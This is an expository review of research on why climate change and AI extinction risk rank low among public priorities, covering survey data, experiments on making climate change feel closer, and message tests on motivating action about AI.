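Climate change can slip down the list over several years even when about as many people still take it seriously. Bruegel's *Europeans still want climate action, but don't trust governments to deliver* (2025) compares surveys from 2020 and 2024 in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. By 2024, Europeans were more concerned about living costs and security, and climate change had fallen to fourth place in a separate EU-wide survey. But no more than about 10% of people in each of the five countries dismissed it as not a big issue, although support for doing everything possible to stop it fell in all five.

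A crisis doesn't always have this effect. KTU's *Europeans are increasingly worried about climate change* reports that the environment rose on Europeans' list of national problems between 2010 and 2020, a decade that began after a financial crisis and ended in a pandemic. Worry can also change within a year. Eco-Business' *The perceived seriousness of climate change is declining amid competing priorities* reports that concern about climate change fell between 2024 and 2025 in every Asian country surveyed by the polling firm GlobeScan except Japan.

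### Political identity

YouGov found that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. Distance alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because both groups saw the same technology advance over those three years. It could still play a part if liberals saw more news that made the danger seem close.

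The split between the parties also looks recent. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. That October, a study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. But in September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

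These surveys asked different questions, which probably exaggerates how quickly the parties separated. The gap was smaller in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, in which 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about any technology ending the human race.

American politicians and voters have been divided over climate change since the 1990s. Liberal Democrats rank it much higher than other voters do, but only 3% of them made it their most important voting issue. Political identity therefore helps explain who calls climate change important, but not why most liberal Democrats still put another issue first.

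In Europe, supporters of the main parties differ more over the priority of climate change than over concern about it. Bruegel reports that roughly two-thirds of conservative, liberal, social democratic and left-wing supporters were concerned about climate change. About half of left-wing and social democratic supporters put it among the EU's top three priorities, compared with four in ten conservatives and liberals. Among Green supporters, 86% were concerned and 69% made it a top-three priority.

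These differences don't show that parties shape their supporters' views, because people also choose parties they already agree with. Bruegel argues that voters take cues from politicians. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of people who attributed climate change mainly to human activity fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in every country but France. Bruegel blames campaigning by populist and far-right parties. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the surveys didn't test whether the campaigns caused the change.

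### What people think others think

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Someone who worries about climate change but wrongly thinks her neighbours don't may see little point in raising it with them. If enough people make this mistake, a widely shared concern could get little public discussion and put little pressure on politicians.

For the World Risk Poll in 2025, Gallup asked people in 140 countries and territories how serious a threat climate change was to their country over the next 20 years, and what they believed most others there thought. *Alone together* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026), the report on the poll's 143,000 interviews, finds that 40% of adults called the threat very serious, while 31% believed most others would.

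The gap was largest in high-income countries, where 49% called the threat very serious but only 20% thought most others did. No other income group had a gap of more than five points. In the United States, the figures were 51% and 10%, according to Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety*.

Gallup concludes that people in rich countries vastly underestimate each other's concern, but the question can't establish that. In high-income countries, 49% said "very serious" and 30% "somewhat serious", so the median answer was "somewhat serious". A respondent who attributed this view to most other people would be roughly right. If everyone did so, the gap between the share who said "very serious" and the share who attributed that answer to most others would be 49 points, without anyone having misjudged their compatriots.

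That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was small in poorer countries, where "very serious" was also a minority view. People in rich countries may hear more public argument about climate change and take it as evidence that others don't care.

In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) found that their 3,653 participants in 11 countries underestimated how common pro-climate views were. The gap ranged from 7.5 points in Indonesia to 20.8 points in Brazil. The researchers then told some participants how many people actually held these views.

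The correction had little effect. Willingness to express a pro-climate opinion rose by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 90% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) of −0.02 to 0.11. Lloyd's Register Foundation cites other research in which correcting the error raised support for climate policy in the short term, but says too little research has tested whether the effects last.

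Misjudging other people's views is also unlikely to explain why climate change ranks low in a poll, because respondents answer in private and don't need anyone else's agreement to put it first. The error might matter indirectly, by keeping people quiet and leaving more room in public debate for other issues. Even then, correcting it once in a survey would probably do little, because people would still hear few others talking about the climate.

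### Lack of control and distrust

People usually fear a danger more when they feel unable to control it. Weber describes research in which people dread hazards that they can't control and that could kill many people at once, such as nuclear accidents. She suggests that gradual climate change alarms people less partly because they imagine they could adapt, for instance by moving from Miami to Vancouver.

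Doubting that governments can do anything about a danger may have a different effect, leaving people worried but unwilling to support action. Among Germans Bruegel surveyed in 2024, trust in parliament made much more difference to what people wanted done about climate change than to whether they were concerned about it. Of those who trusted parliament, 70% were concerned and about three-quarters thought the focus should be on stopping climate change. Of those who did not, 56% were concerned and 40% wanted to focus on stopping it, while nearly half preferred adapting to it.

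People's expectations about money followed a similar pattern. Germans who expected their finances to worsen were eight points more likely to be concerned about the climate than those who expected them to improve, but 11 points less likely to emphasise stopping climate change. Distance can't easily explain why the same group was more worried but less supportive of action. They may have expected climate policy to cost them money, which is a different objection from distrust.

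People may also give an issue low priority because they think their government is handling it. The European Investment Bank describes a "thermostatic" model, in which the public demands less policy as the government visibly supplies more. Someone who thinks climate policy is futile and someone who thinks it is working could both leave climate change off their list of priorities, and a ranking alone wouldn't show which view they held.

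People who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, perhaps because that step relieves the worry. Weber calls this the single action bias. In the early 1990s, she found that farmers concerned about global warming changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Some may have decided that one precaution was enough.

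### When other problems seem more important

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the statement that year and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Other samples gave quite different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, while about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

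Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of the 31% who disagreed with the statement, 36% said other problems mattered more. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, 22% said it was not a threat yet, 9% said people would keep it under control, and 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction. Some people gave more than one reason.

Only about 11% of everyone surveyed put other problems first. The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war also invited this objection, and some people may have rejected the comparison while still wanting action on AI. Distance also played a part, since some people put other problems first because they were more immediate. Younger objectors gave this answer more often than older ones (43% against 28%), and many people named climate change. Some of them apparently ranked AI low because they considered climate change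 a higher priority.

These answers are now more than three years old, and people can't always identify the reasons for their views. More recent surveys suggest that doubts about the danger have weakened more than the tendency to put other problems first. Most Americans now say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but fewer than half of voters want Congress to make AI laws a high priority.

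Putting living costs or a war first can be sensible. A crisis can make one problem more urgent without making others less serious. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this "rational prioritization", in which people under acute threat deliberately tolerate a slower danger temporarily. People who reason this way should still call climate change serious during a pandemic, as most of the British panel did.

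How much an action would reduce a risk matters as much as the size of the risk. Suppose a voter accepts the median American estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction this century, or about one in 2,000 a year, and values her own life at $10 million. Eliminating the risk would be worth $5,000 a year to her. A programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth $500, so she could reasonably prefer a policy that cut her energy bills by $600. If the programme halved the risk, it would be worth $2,500 and she should prefer it.

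Considering the benefits to her fellow citizens as well might not change the answer, because lower bills would help them too. Considering foreigners or future generations would change it, because the programme protects them but lower bills don't help them. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore rank it differently because they disagree about whether governments can reduce it or whose lives should count.

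Baron (2006) sets out a similar argument, made by the economist Thomas Schelling, about how rich countries should respond to climate change. Schelling's view is that any attempt to undo global warming that was large enough to matter would be enormously expensive, and that there are much cheaper ways to help the people in greatest need. This is a serious case for putting global poverty first, but a much weaker case for putting petrol prices in a rich country first, because the people Schelling wanted to help mostly live elsewhere.

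An article in Grist, an American environmental magazine, points out that two people can agree on all the science and still disagree about whether society should act. For example, one might argue that our descendants will be richer and better able to cope. That may be reasonable for moderate warming, but it fails for extinction, which would leave no descendants, and it is weak for any catastrophe that would prevent them from becoming richer.

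Bruegel found that poorer households in its five countries ranked climate change hardly any lower than richer ones did, which suggests that financial hardship is not the main reason for its low ranking. The state of the wider economy may matter more. Euro Security's *Scientist calls for more environmental understanding with economic security* reports a study of 206 European regions by Jonas Peisker, who found that people took more interest in environmental issues when incomes were relatively high and inflation was low. Both findings could be true if inflation makes people worry about the country's economy whether or not they are struggling themselves.

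Some evidence also suggests that people don't rank these risks by careful reasoning. When Coleman and colleagues taught participants to weigh the probability of a harm against its size, the participants' estimates of extinction risk fell but their priorities hardly changed. Even rankings that are sensible at the time can lead to poor results over several decades, because a war, a recession or a rise in prices is nearly always near the top of the list. Voters who always deal with the most urgent problem first may therefore never get to one that needs decades of preparation.

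## Does making climate change feel closer change what people support or do?

Many campaigns show people what climate change will do to their own town or family. Researchers call this proximising, which means presenting a risk as closer in time, place, identity or likelihood to raise concern or prompt action. It can make people slightly more convinced that climate change is a serious threat and, in some groups, more supportive of climate policies. But in a trial in 63 countries, it didn't lead people to do more about climate change and may have led them to do less.

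### Feeling close and wanting to act

Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, studied how distant climate change seemed to a nationally representative British sample. The survey consisted of 1,822 face-to-face interviews between January and March 2010, according to the University of Nottingham's *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*. People were more concerned if they were more certain that climate change was happening, expected its effects sooner, and thought it would affect their own area and people like them.

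But people in the British survey who thought of climate change as a distant threat were more motivated to act, as Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) point out in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*. This may be because people who expect it to devastate poor countries see it as distant but want to act for the victims' sake. Spence nevertheless said in the university's release that people would be more likely to act sustainably if climate change became "more real" to them.

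Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, found little evidence that distance is a major barrier to action. In the 27 opinion polls they reviewed, from several parts of the world, most people saw climate change as happening now and nearby, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). In 1997, almost half of Americans already thought it was under way. Van Valkengoed and colleagues also found that people who see climate change as more distant don't consistently do less about it, and in some studies were more willing to support action.

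People who see climate change as close may still expect others to suffer more, but they would learn little from a campaign telling them that it is already here. Van Valkengoed also told Grist that the myth that the public sees the problem as remote could help explain why people underestimate how others see climate change.

Surveys like these can't show whether distance affects action, because people who feel close to climate change differ from other people in many ways. Suppose people who accept climate science are more likely than sceptics to see climate change as close and to support a carbon tax, but closeness makes no difference to support within either group. A survey of both groups together would still find more support for the tax among people who see climate change as close.

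| | See it as close | Of these, support the tax | See it as distant | Of these, support the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who accept climate science | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| 100 sceptics | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

Persuading every sceptic that climate change is close would not increase support for the tax, even though the bottom row shows twice as much support among people who see it as close. Wanting action could also make climate change seem closer, if people who already want it pay more attention to signs of climate change nearby. A survey can also hide a real effect of closeness, for example if well-informed people are more willing to act but also know that the worst harm will occur far away. Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to different messages.

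### Changing the place or the date

Most of the early experiments compared local impacts with faraway ones. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) found four that had tested the effect on people's motivation to act, and none clearly supported the strategy of making climate change feel closer.

In 2008, Shwom, Dan and Dietz gave people information about climate trends in either their region or the whole country, and both groups supported climate policies equally. In *Framing and Communicating Climate Change*, Spence and Pidgeon (2010) showed people in Britain a text, a map and photographs of flooding in either the UK or continental Europe, and the two groups' attitudes to reducing climate change did not differ detectably. In 2015, Schoenefeld and McCauley compared local information, global information and no information. They found no significant difference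 in how important people thought climate change was, what they intended to do about it or which policies they supported.

Scannell and Gifford had more success in 2013 with posters about local forest fires, beetle infestations or rising seas. People who saw one of these posters were more engaged with climate change than people who saw no poster, but people who saw a poster about rising seas worldwide were not. The researchers didn't compare the local and global posters directly, so the study doesn't show that the local ones worked better. If the local posters had raised engagement by six points and the global poster by four, each with a margin of error of five, only the local effect would have exceeded its margin of error, but the two-point difference could easily have been chance. The posters also described different kinds of harm, so fires and beetles may have been more engaging for reasons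 other than distance.

Brügger, Morton and Dessai then ran their own experiment with 80 psychology students in the UK. Half of the texts about climate change mentioned "the UK" three times, and the other half mentioned the whole world in the same places. Average support for policies to limit climate change was 3.58 out of five with the UK text and 3.54 with the global one. Students' intentions to help limit climate change themselves averaged 3.43 with both. The choice of text also made no detectable difference to their support for adapting to climate change or their own intentions to adapt.

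The experiment had only about 40 people in each group, so the difference in policy support (d = 0.08) is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter to a campaign. The texts may also have been too weak to change how distant climate change felt. When the same researchers tested a longer version that mentioned places more than 20 times, the 88 people who rated its distance gave similar answers whichever text they had read. If a message doesn't change how distant a risk feels, an experiment can show that the message is ineffective, but not much about whether distance matters.

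Van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change seemed, and found very little evidence that doing so increased climate action, UNSW reports. In some of the studies, for example, videos of local and distant impacts led to similar intentions.

The evidence on dates is thinner. A forecast can give a fixed date and an uncertain amount of damage, or a fixed amount of damage and an uncertain date. Someone who reads the second kind might feel that the damage is bound to happen and that only the timing is in doubt. Ballard and Lewandowsky reported evidence for this idea in 2015, but *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?*, a 2019 replication study, describes two failed attempts to reproduce their result. Rewording a forecast this way therefore does not reliably make climate change seem more certain.

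### Why a nearby threat may not move people

Brügger and colleagues propose three reasons why making climate change feel closer might work for some people, do nothing for others and discourage the rest. One, from construal level theory, is that a message about next summer in people's own town may draw their attention to practical details, such as the cost of a heat pump, and away from values such as protecting others or nature. This explanation has become less convincing since large experiments found that distance hardly changes how abstractly people think.

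Another reason is that people don't always care most about where they live. A map of a town's flooded high street may alarm a woman who has lived there all her life but not someone who has just moved there for work. Someone who thinks of herself as a citizen of the world may be more upset by melting ice sheets. Local messages should therefore work best on people with strong ties to the place.

People may find it hardest to hear that climate change is close when it threatens something they love. Brügger and colleagues argue that these people want to stop feeling afraid, and that reducing the threat is only one way to do that. If they don't know what to do, or think that nothing they do will help, they may avoid the subject, question the science or decide that solving the problem is up to governments and large companies. If Brügger and colleagues are right, telling people that climate change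 is close should work better alongside an action that they can afford and believe will make a difference.

If all three explanations are partly right, an average effect of zero could result from large effects in opposite directions. A message that raised support by five points in half of the audience and lowered it by five in the other half would appear to do nothing. But a message that affected nobody would give the same average, and researchers who search the data for groups that responded are likely to find some by chance.

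Brügger, Morton and Dessai predicted one such group in advance. They expected people to rely more on fear when thinking about nearby climate change. Among the more fearful of the 80 students, those who read the UK text were more supportive of policies to limit climate change than those who read the global text. Among the less fearful, which text they read made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to induce fear by showing people either a frightening or a calmer video. The predicted pattern appeared when they compared people who reported more fear with those who reported less, but not when they compared the groups who watched different videos. Fearful people may also be better informed or more politically engaged, so this result has the same weakness as the surveys.

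### The trial in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested making climate change feel closer on a far larger scale, alongside ten other strategies. They analysed results from 59,440 people in 63 countries, collected between July 2022 and July 2023. About four-fifths came from online survey platforms. The team chose the 11 interventions from 36 ideas submitted by researchers around the world. They randomly assigned each participant to one intervention or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*, with about 5,000 people in each group.

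| Intervention | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Decreasing psychological distance | Read about two recent disasters in their region, then wrote about how climate change would affect them, their family and their community, as if it were happening today |
| Letter to future generations | Wrote to a child, who would read the letter as an adult in about 2055, about what they had done to protect the planet |
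| Future self | Wrote a letter to themselves from the year 2030 |
| Negative emotion | Read a bleak account of the consequences of climate change, with pictures |
| Effective collective action | Read about successful campaigns and about solving past problems, such as damage to the ozone layer |
| Working together | Read a flier inviting them to join others in cutting emissions |
| Dynamic norms | Read that more and more people are taking action |
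| Correcting misjudgements of others | Guessed how many people in their country call climate change an emergency, then saw the real figure |
| Scientific consensus | Read that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that climate change is happening, mainly because of human activity |
| Threat to the national way of life | Read that protecting the environment is patriotic |
| Loyalty and authority | Read that scientists and military experts agree on the problem and that clean energy is their nation's solution, then saw someone holding the national flag |

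Vlasceanu and colleagues measured four outcomes. For two of them, participants rated the accuracy of four statements from 0 to 100, such as that climate change "poses a serious threat to humanity", and their support for nine policies on a similar scale. For another, they said whether they would share a social media post about the climate benefits of eating less meat and dairy.

The last outcome was a real action. Participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant one tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight. They made the task dull so that helping the environment would take effort, and participants could stop at any time. The project planted 333,333 trees in total.

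Decreasing psychological distance raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points out of 100 (94% credible interval 1.6 to 2.9), more than any other intervention. The letter to a future reader raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2). The bleak account increased willingness to share the post by 12.1% (9.8% to 14.6%). No intervention led people to plant more trees than the control group did. Decreasing distance, the letter, the bleak account and the appeal to work together all seemed to reduce tree planting.

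The gains in belief and policy support are small, partly because there was little room for improvement. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, and the distance exercise closed about a sixth of the remaining gap. It raised belief most among people who were unsure about climate change and also raised it among sceptics. It increased policy support among people with moderate to high belief, but hardly at all among sceptics. The letter worked at nearly every level of belief. The bleak account seemed to reduce policy support among people with low to moderate belief, even though it made sceptics more willing to share the post.

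The effect of the distance exercise is hard to interpret because the exercise did much more than bring climate change closer. Participants read that humans are undoubtedly the main cause of climate change and then rated whether human activities cause it, so some may simply have learned or remembered the answer. The exercise also combined place, time and social identity, so the trial can't show which kind of closeness mattered. The four outcomes did not include how distant climate change felt or how high a priority people gave it.

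The drop in tree planting may have come from tiredness rather than from closeness discouraging action. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who had just written several sentences for a survey may not have wanted to spend more time searching for numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues accounted for the time people had spent, five interventions seemed to increase tree planting, including scientific consensus and dynamic norms, but decreasing distance was not one of them. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who take their time over a task differ from people who rush it, so the analysis can't fully separate tiredness from discouragement.

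Another possibility is that people who had just thought about huge disasters felt that planting a few trees was pointless. Either way, the trial does not support the idea that making climate change feel closer leads people to put in more effort. About half of the participants completed all eight pages, which limited how much any intervention could increase effort, but the other half had plenty of room to do more.

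The trial also shows why surveys can mislead about whether raising support for climate policies will raise action. In every group, people who were more supportive planted more trees. But writing the letter raised support more than any other intervention did, and people who wrote it seem to have planted fewer trees than the control group. People who already care more may do more, even if a five-minute exercise that makes others care slightly more doesn't change what they do.

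In a linked study, behavioural scientists predicted the effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Like proximising, giving people feedback on their carbon footprints is a popular strategy that has disappointed. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 comparison of interventions, found that it failed to change behaviour, although major environmental agencies promote it.

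### Did the lake freeze?

Another way to make climate change noticeable is to show when it crosses a threshold that people care about. Average winter temperatures rise slowly and vary a lot from year to year, so a graph of them can look unimpressive. A graph of whether a lake froze each winter presents that warming as a series of yes-or-no events.

In 2025, Liu, Snell and colleagues compared two kinds of graph in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They told 799 Americans about Townsville, an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen completely in each of those years. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

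People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of ten on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The result held in a repeat of the experiment, in a version that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and in one with data from five real lakes (d = 0.49).

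Liu and colleagues think the lake graph works partly by creating an illusion of sudden change. In a further experiment, 73% of people shown a lake graph thought they saw a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those shown a temperature graph. The data contained no such point, because the researchers had made the chance of freezing fall steadily. People who thought they saw one also rated the effect of climate change higher.

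To explain the illusion, the researchers built a statistical model that looks for the year in which a sudden change is most likely to have happened. For each year *i*, it calculates

P(change at *i*, given the data) ∝ P(data up to *i*, given the old pattern) × P(data after *i*, given the new pattern).

For the lake, a pattern is a fixed chance of freezing each winter. If the lake froze in nine of the first ten winters and three of the next ten, a fall in that chance from 90% to 30% makes those results about 60 times more likely than a constant 60% chance does. For temperatures, a pattern is an average with normal variation around it, which can easily hide a slow rise. The model therefore identified particular years as turning points more readily for lakes than for temperatures. But it assumes one sudden change and can't represent a gradual one, so it is better at explaining why some years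 stand out than why people overlook the gradual decline.

The illusion is probably only part of the explanation. Someone who learns that a lake has stopped freezing also learns that the town is losing its skating, which a temperature graph doesn't show, so it is sensible to rate the town as more affected. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with labels giving a temperature above or below 29°F. The more emotive freezing labels made a difference only when the trend was unclear.

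All of these experiments took about two minutes and measured how much people thought climate change had affected a place, not their worry, policy support or action. So the effect of 0.40 on the perceived impact on one town can't be compared with the 2.3-point gain in belief in the 63-country trial.

### Living through extreme weather

Living through a flood or fire brings climate change closer than any message can, so if distance were the main obstacle to action, people who had been through one should be much more willing to act. Brügger and colleagues describe a British study in which people who had recently experienced a flood were more concerned about climate change, more confident that they could help limit it and more willing to save energy. Other studies found no such differences. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, a 2024 study, also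 notes that many studies find that exposure to disasters has either no effect or complicated effects.

The share of Australians who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022. The psychologist Ben Newell, writing for UNSW, thinks the 2019–20 bushfires were almost certainly part of the reason. But the whole country saw the fires on the news, so we can't tell from this rise how much living through a fire affects concern.

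Experience may have inconsistent effects because people don't always connect it with climate change. A family whose house floods may blame the council for a blocked drain. Slow changes are even easier to miss. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in Florida in which many people couldn't tell that temperatures had risen over five years. Respondents' political affiliation and personal beliefs influenced their sense of risk more than the actual temperatures did. Brügger and colleagues found a more consistent pattern among people who believed climate change had caused what they experienced. These people were more worried about climate change and more supportive of measures to limit it.

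Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries for *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, which examined both exposure to extreme weather and its attribution to climate change. Participants rated how much they thought climate change had increased the impact of six kinds of extreme weather, including floods and heatwaves, in their country. The average rating was 3.8 out of five. They also rated their support for five policies. Most strongly supported protecting forests (82%) and using more sustainable energy (75%), but far fewer strongly supported higher taxes on fossil fuels (29%) or high-emission foods (22%).

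To measure exposure, the researchers estimated what share of each country's population had faced seven kinds of extreme weather in an average year over the past few decades. For five of the seven, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive of climate policies. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in countries more exposed to heavy rain, but neither relationship remained significant once the researchers accounted for country size and people's belief in climate change. People who attributed extreme weather to climate change were more supportive of climate policies, whichever kind of weather the researchers looked at.

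The finding on exposure is weaker than it looks for such a large survey. Cologna and colleagues knew how exposed each country was, but not whether a particular participant had ever been in a flood. They were therefore comparing 65 countries rather than some 70,000 people, and those countries also differ in wealth, politics and many other ways. Nearly all participants had lived in a country with heatwaves and heavy rain, so exposure to those events varied little.

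How much exposure mattered also seemed to depend on whether people connected the weather with climate change. Among people who saw little connection, support for climate policies was higher in countries more exposed to droughts, floods and wildfires. People who saw a strong connection tended to support the policies regardless of exposure to these events. For heatwaves and tropical cyclones, exposure mattered more among people who saw a strong connection. These results suggest that experience can sometimes affect what people support without a prior belief in climate change.

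The finding on attribution doesn't prove that linking a flood to climate change wins support for climate policy, because people who already support climate action may be quicker to make that link, as Cologna and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax will reject both the link and the carbon tax, like the sceptics in the hypothetical survey of 200 people.

A better test would tell some randomly chosen people that climate change had made a recent local disaster worse. The distance exercise in the 63-country trial came close to this by presenting recent disasters in each participant's region as consequences of climate change. It strengthened belief slightly and raised policy support among people who already largely accepted climate change, but it didn't lead them to plant more trees.

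The table covers only experiments that assigned people to different messages, so it leaves out the surveys on extreme weather.

| Intervention | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regional instead of national trends (Shwom and colleagues) | Policy support | No detectable difference |
| Flooding in the UK instead of continental Europe (Spence and Pidgeon) | Attitudes to limiting climate change | No detectable difference |
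| Local poster instead of no poster (Scannell and Gifford) | Engagement with climate change | Higher |
| Text about the UK instead of the world (Brügger, Morton and Dessai) | Policy support and intentions | No detectable difference |
| Longer text about the UK instead of the world (Brügger, Morton and Dessai) | How distant climate change felt | No detectable difference |
| Decreasing distance (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Belief | +2.3 points out of 100 |
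| | Trees planted | Apparently fewer |
| Letter to future generations (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Policy support | +2.6 points out of 100 |
| | Trees planted | Apparently fewer |
| Negative emotion (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Willingness to share a post | +12.1% |
| | Trees planted | Apparently fewer |
| Lake graph instead of temperature graph (Liu and colleagues) | Perceived impact on a town | d = 0.40 |

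## Which messages make the public care about AI risk?

Messages about jobs, children and the environment seem more likely to move people to act on AI than messages about human extinction. Extinction ranked last in both an American message test and a British trial. Neither study shows that extinction warnings have no effect. A series of prominent warnings in September 2026 coincided with a small rise in Americans' concern about AI. People have acted most visibly against data centres near their homes, but most of these opponents are worried about water and electricity bills rather than catastrophe.

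### Eighteen messages in competition

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

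Respondents therefore read 15 × 4 = 60 messages, seeing each of the 18 an average of 3.3 times and each theme about ten times. In this method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), respondents have to choose between messages, so they can't give all of them top marks. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as the least compelling from the number of times they picked it as the most compelling.

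Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so the theme's high average didn't depend on one good message. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth of the six themes.

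Messages about weapons of mass destruction were also about mass death, yet they received middling scores, which is another reason to doubt that people simply avoid the subject of death. People may find it easier to believe that someone would deliberately use a weapon than that an AI system would escape control. If so, the more important obstacle would be how likely people think the threat is.

With only three messages per theme, the effect of the theme is hard to separate from the effect of the wording. One message, about a chatbot therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did badly enough to pull down the whole mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as "most compelling" roughly as often as "least compelling". Trippenbach and colleagues think that the theme mattered more than the wording, because messages about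 jobs and children did well in several styles. But better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher.

The test also had no control group, so it ranks the messages but doesn't show whether any of them works. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive.

| What people read | Sign a petition, case A | Sign a petition, case B |
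|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| A message about extinction | 18 in 100 | 6 in 100 |
| A message about jobs | 20 in 100 | 11 in 100 |

A MaxDiff test could rank a jobs message above an extinction message in either of two situations. The extinction message might nearly double the number of signatures and work almost as well as the jobs message. Or it might put people off, while the jobs message barely helps.

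Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do poorly, and nobody checked whether they later signed or wrote anything. Trippenbach and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in their focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore score best in a comparison of messages but lead people to sign up for a course instead of writing to their representative.

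The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, organisations that campaign or advise on AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want laws to reduce it, so they have no obvious reason to play it down. But they were also testing their own argument that extinction is a poor campaign theme, and they chose the messages themselves.

### A British trial with a real petition

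Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, ran a trial in March 2026 that avoided some of these problems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, describes the results. The researchers recruited 3,467 British adults and recorded their analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act.

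On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the highest-scoring harm. If so, the scores are relative, and the 14 doesn't necessarily mean that extinction made a seventh as many people willing to act as environmental harms did.

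By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a prediction, although it takes very little effort when a researcher has just presented the petition. The figure also covers all participants together, so it doesn't show how many signed because of what they read about extinction.

The British result strengthens the American one because extinction came last in both studies, even though they used different methods in different countries. Jobs came first in the United States, but in Britain they scored well below environmental harms, which Trippenbach and colleagues hadn't included in the American test. The ranking depends on which themes are tested, so the American result doesn't show that jobs are the best theme for a campaign, only that they did best among those six.

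The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were more willing to act when the harm was happening now and when it affected others, especially those they felt responsible for. This fits the idea that distance in time and social identity holds people back. But angry people may already have been more politically active, so making people angry wouldn't necessarily make them act. Extinction may also be hard to be angry about, because it hasn't happened yet and it is less clear whom to blame than when a company drains a local river.

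### Can a campaign use both kinds of message?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or job losses, and that campaigners therefore don't have to choose between the two subjects. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, some saw headlines about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's potential benefits.

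The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about 6% of the scale's range. In one experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms dropped by about 4% of its scale's range, but the drop didn't recur in the next experiment and was probably due to chance.

Participants remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe, even after reading about it. This result doesn't show which kind of headline would get more people to sign a petition.

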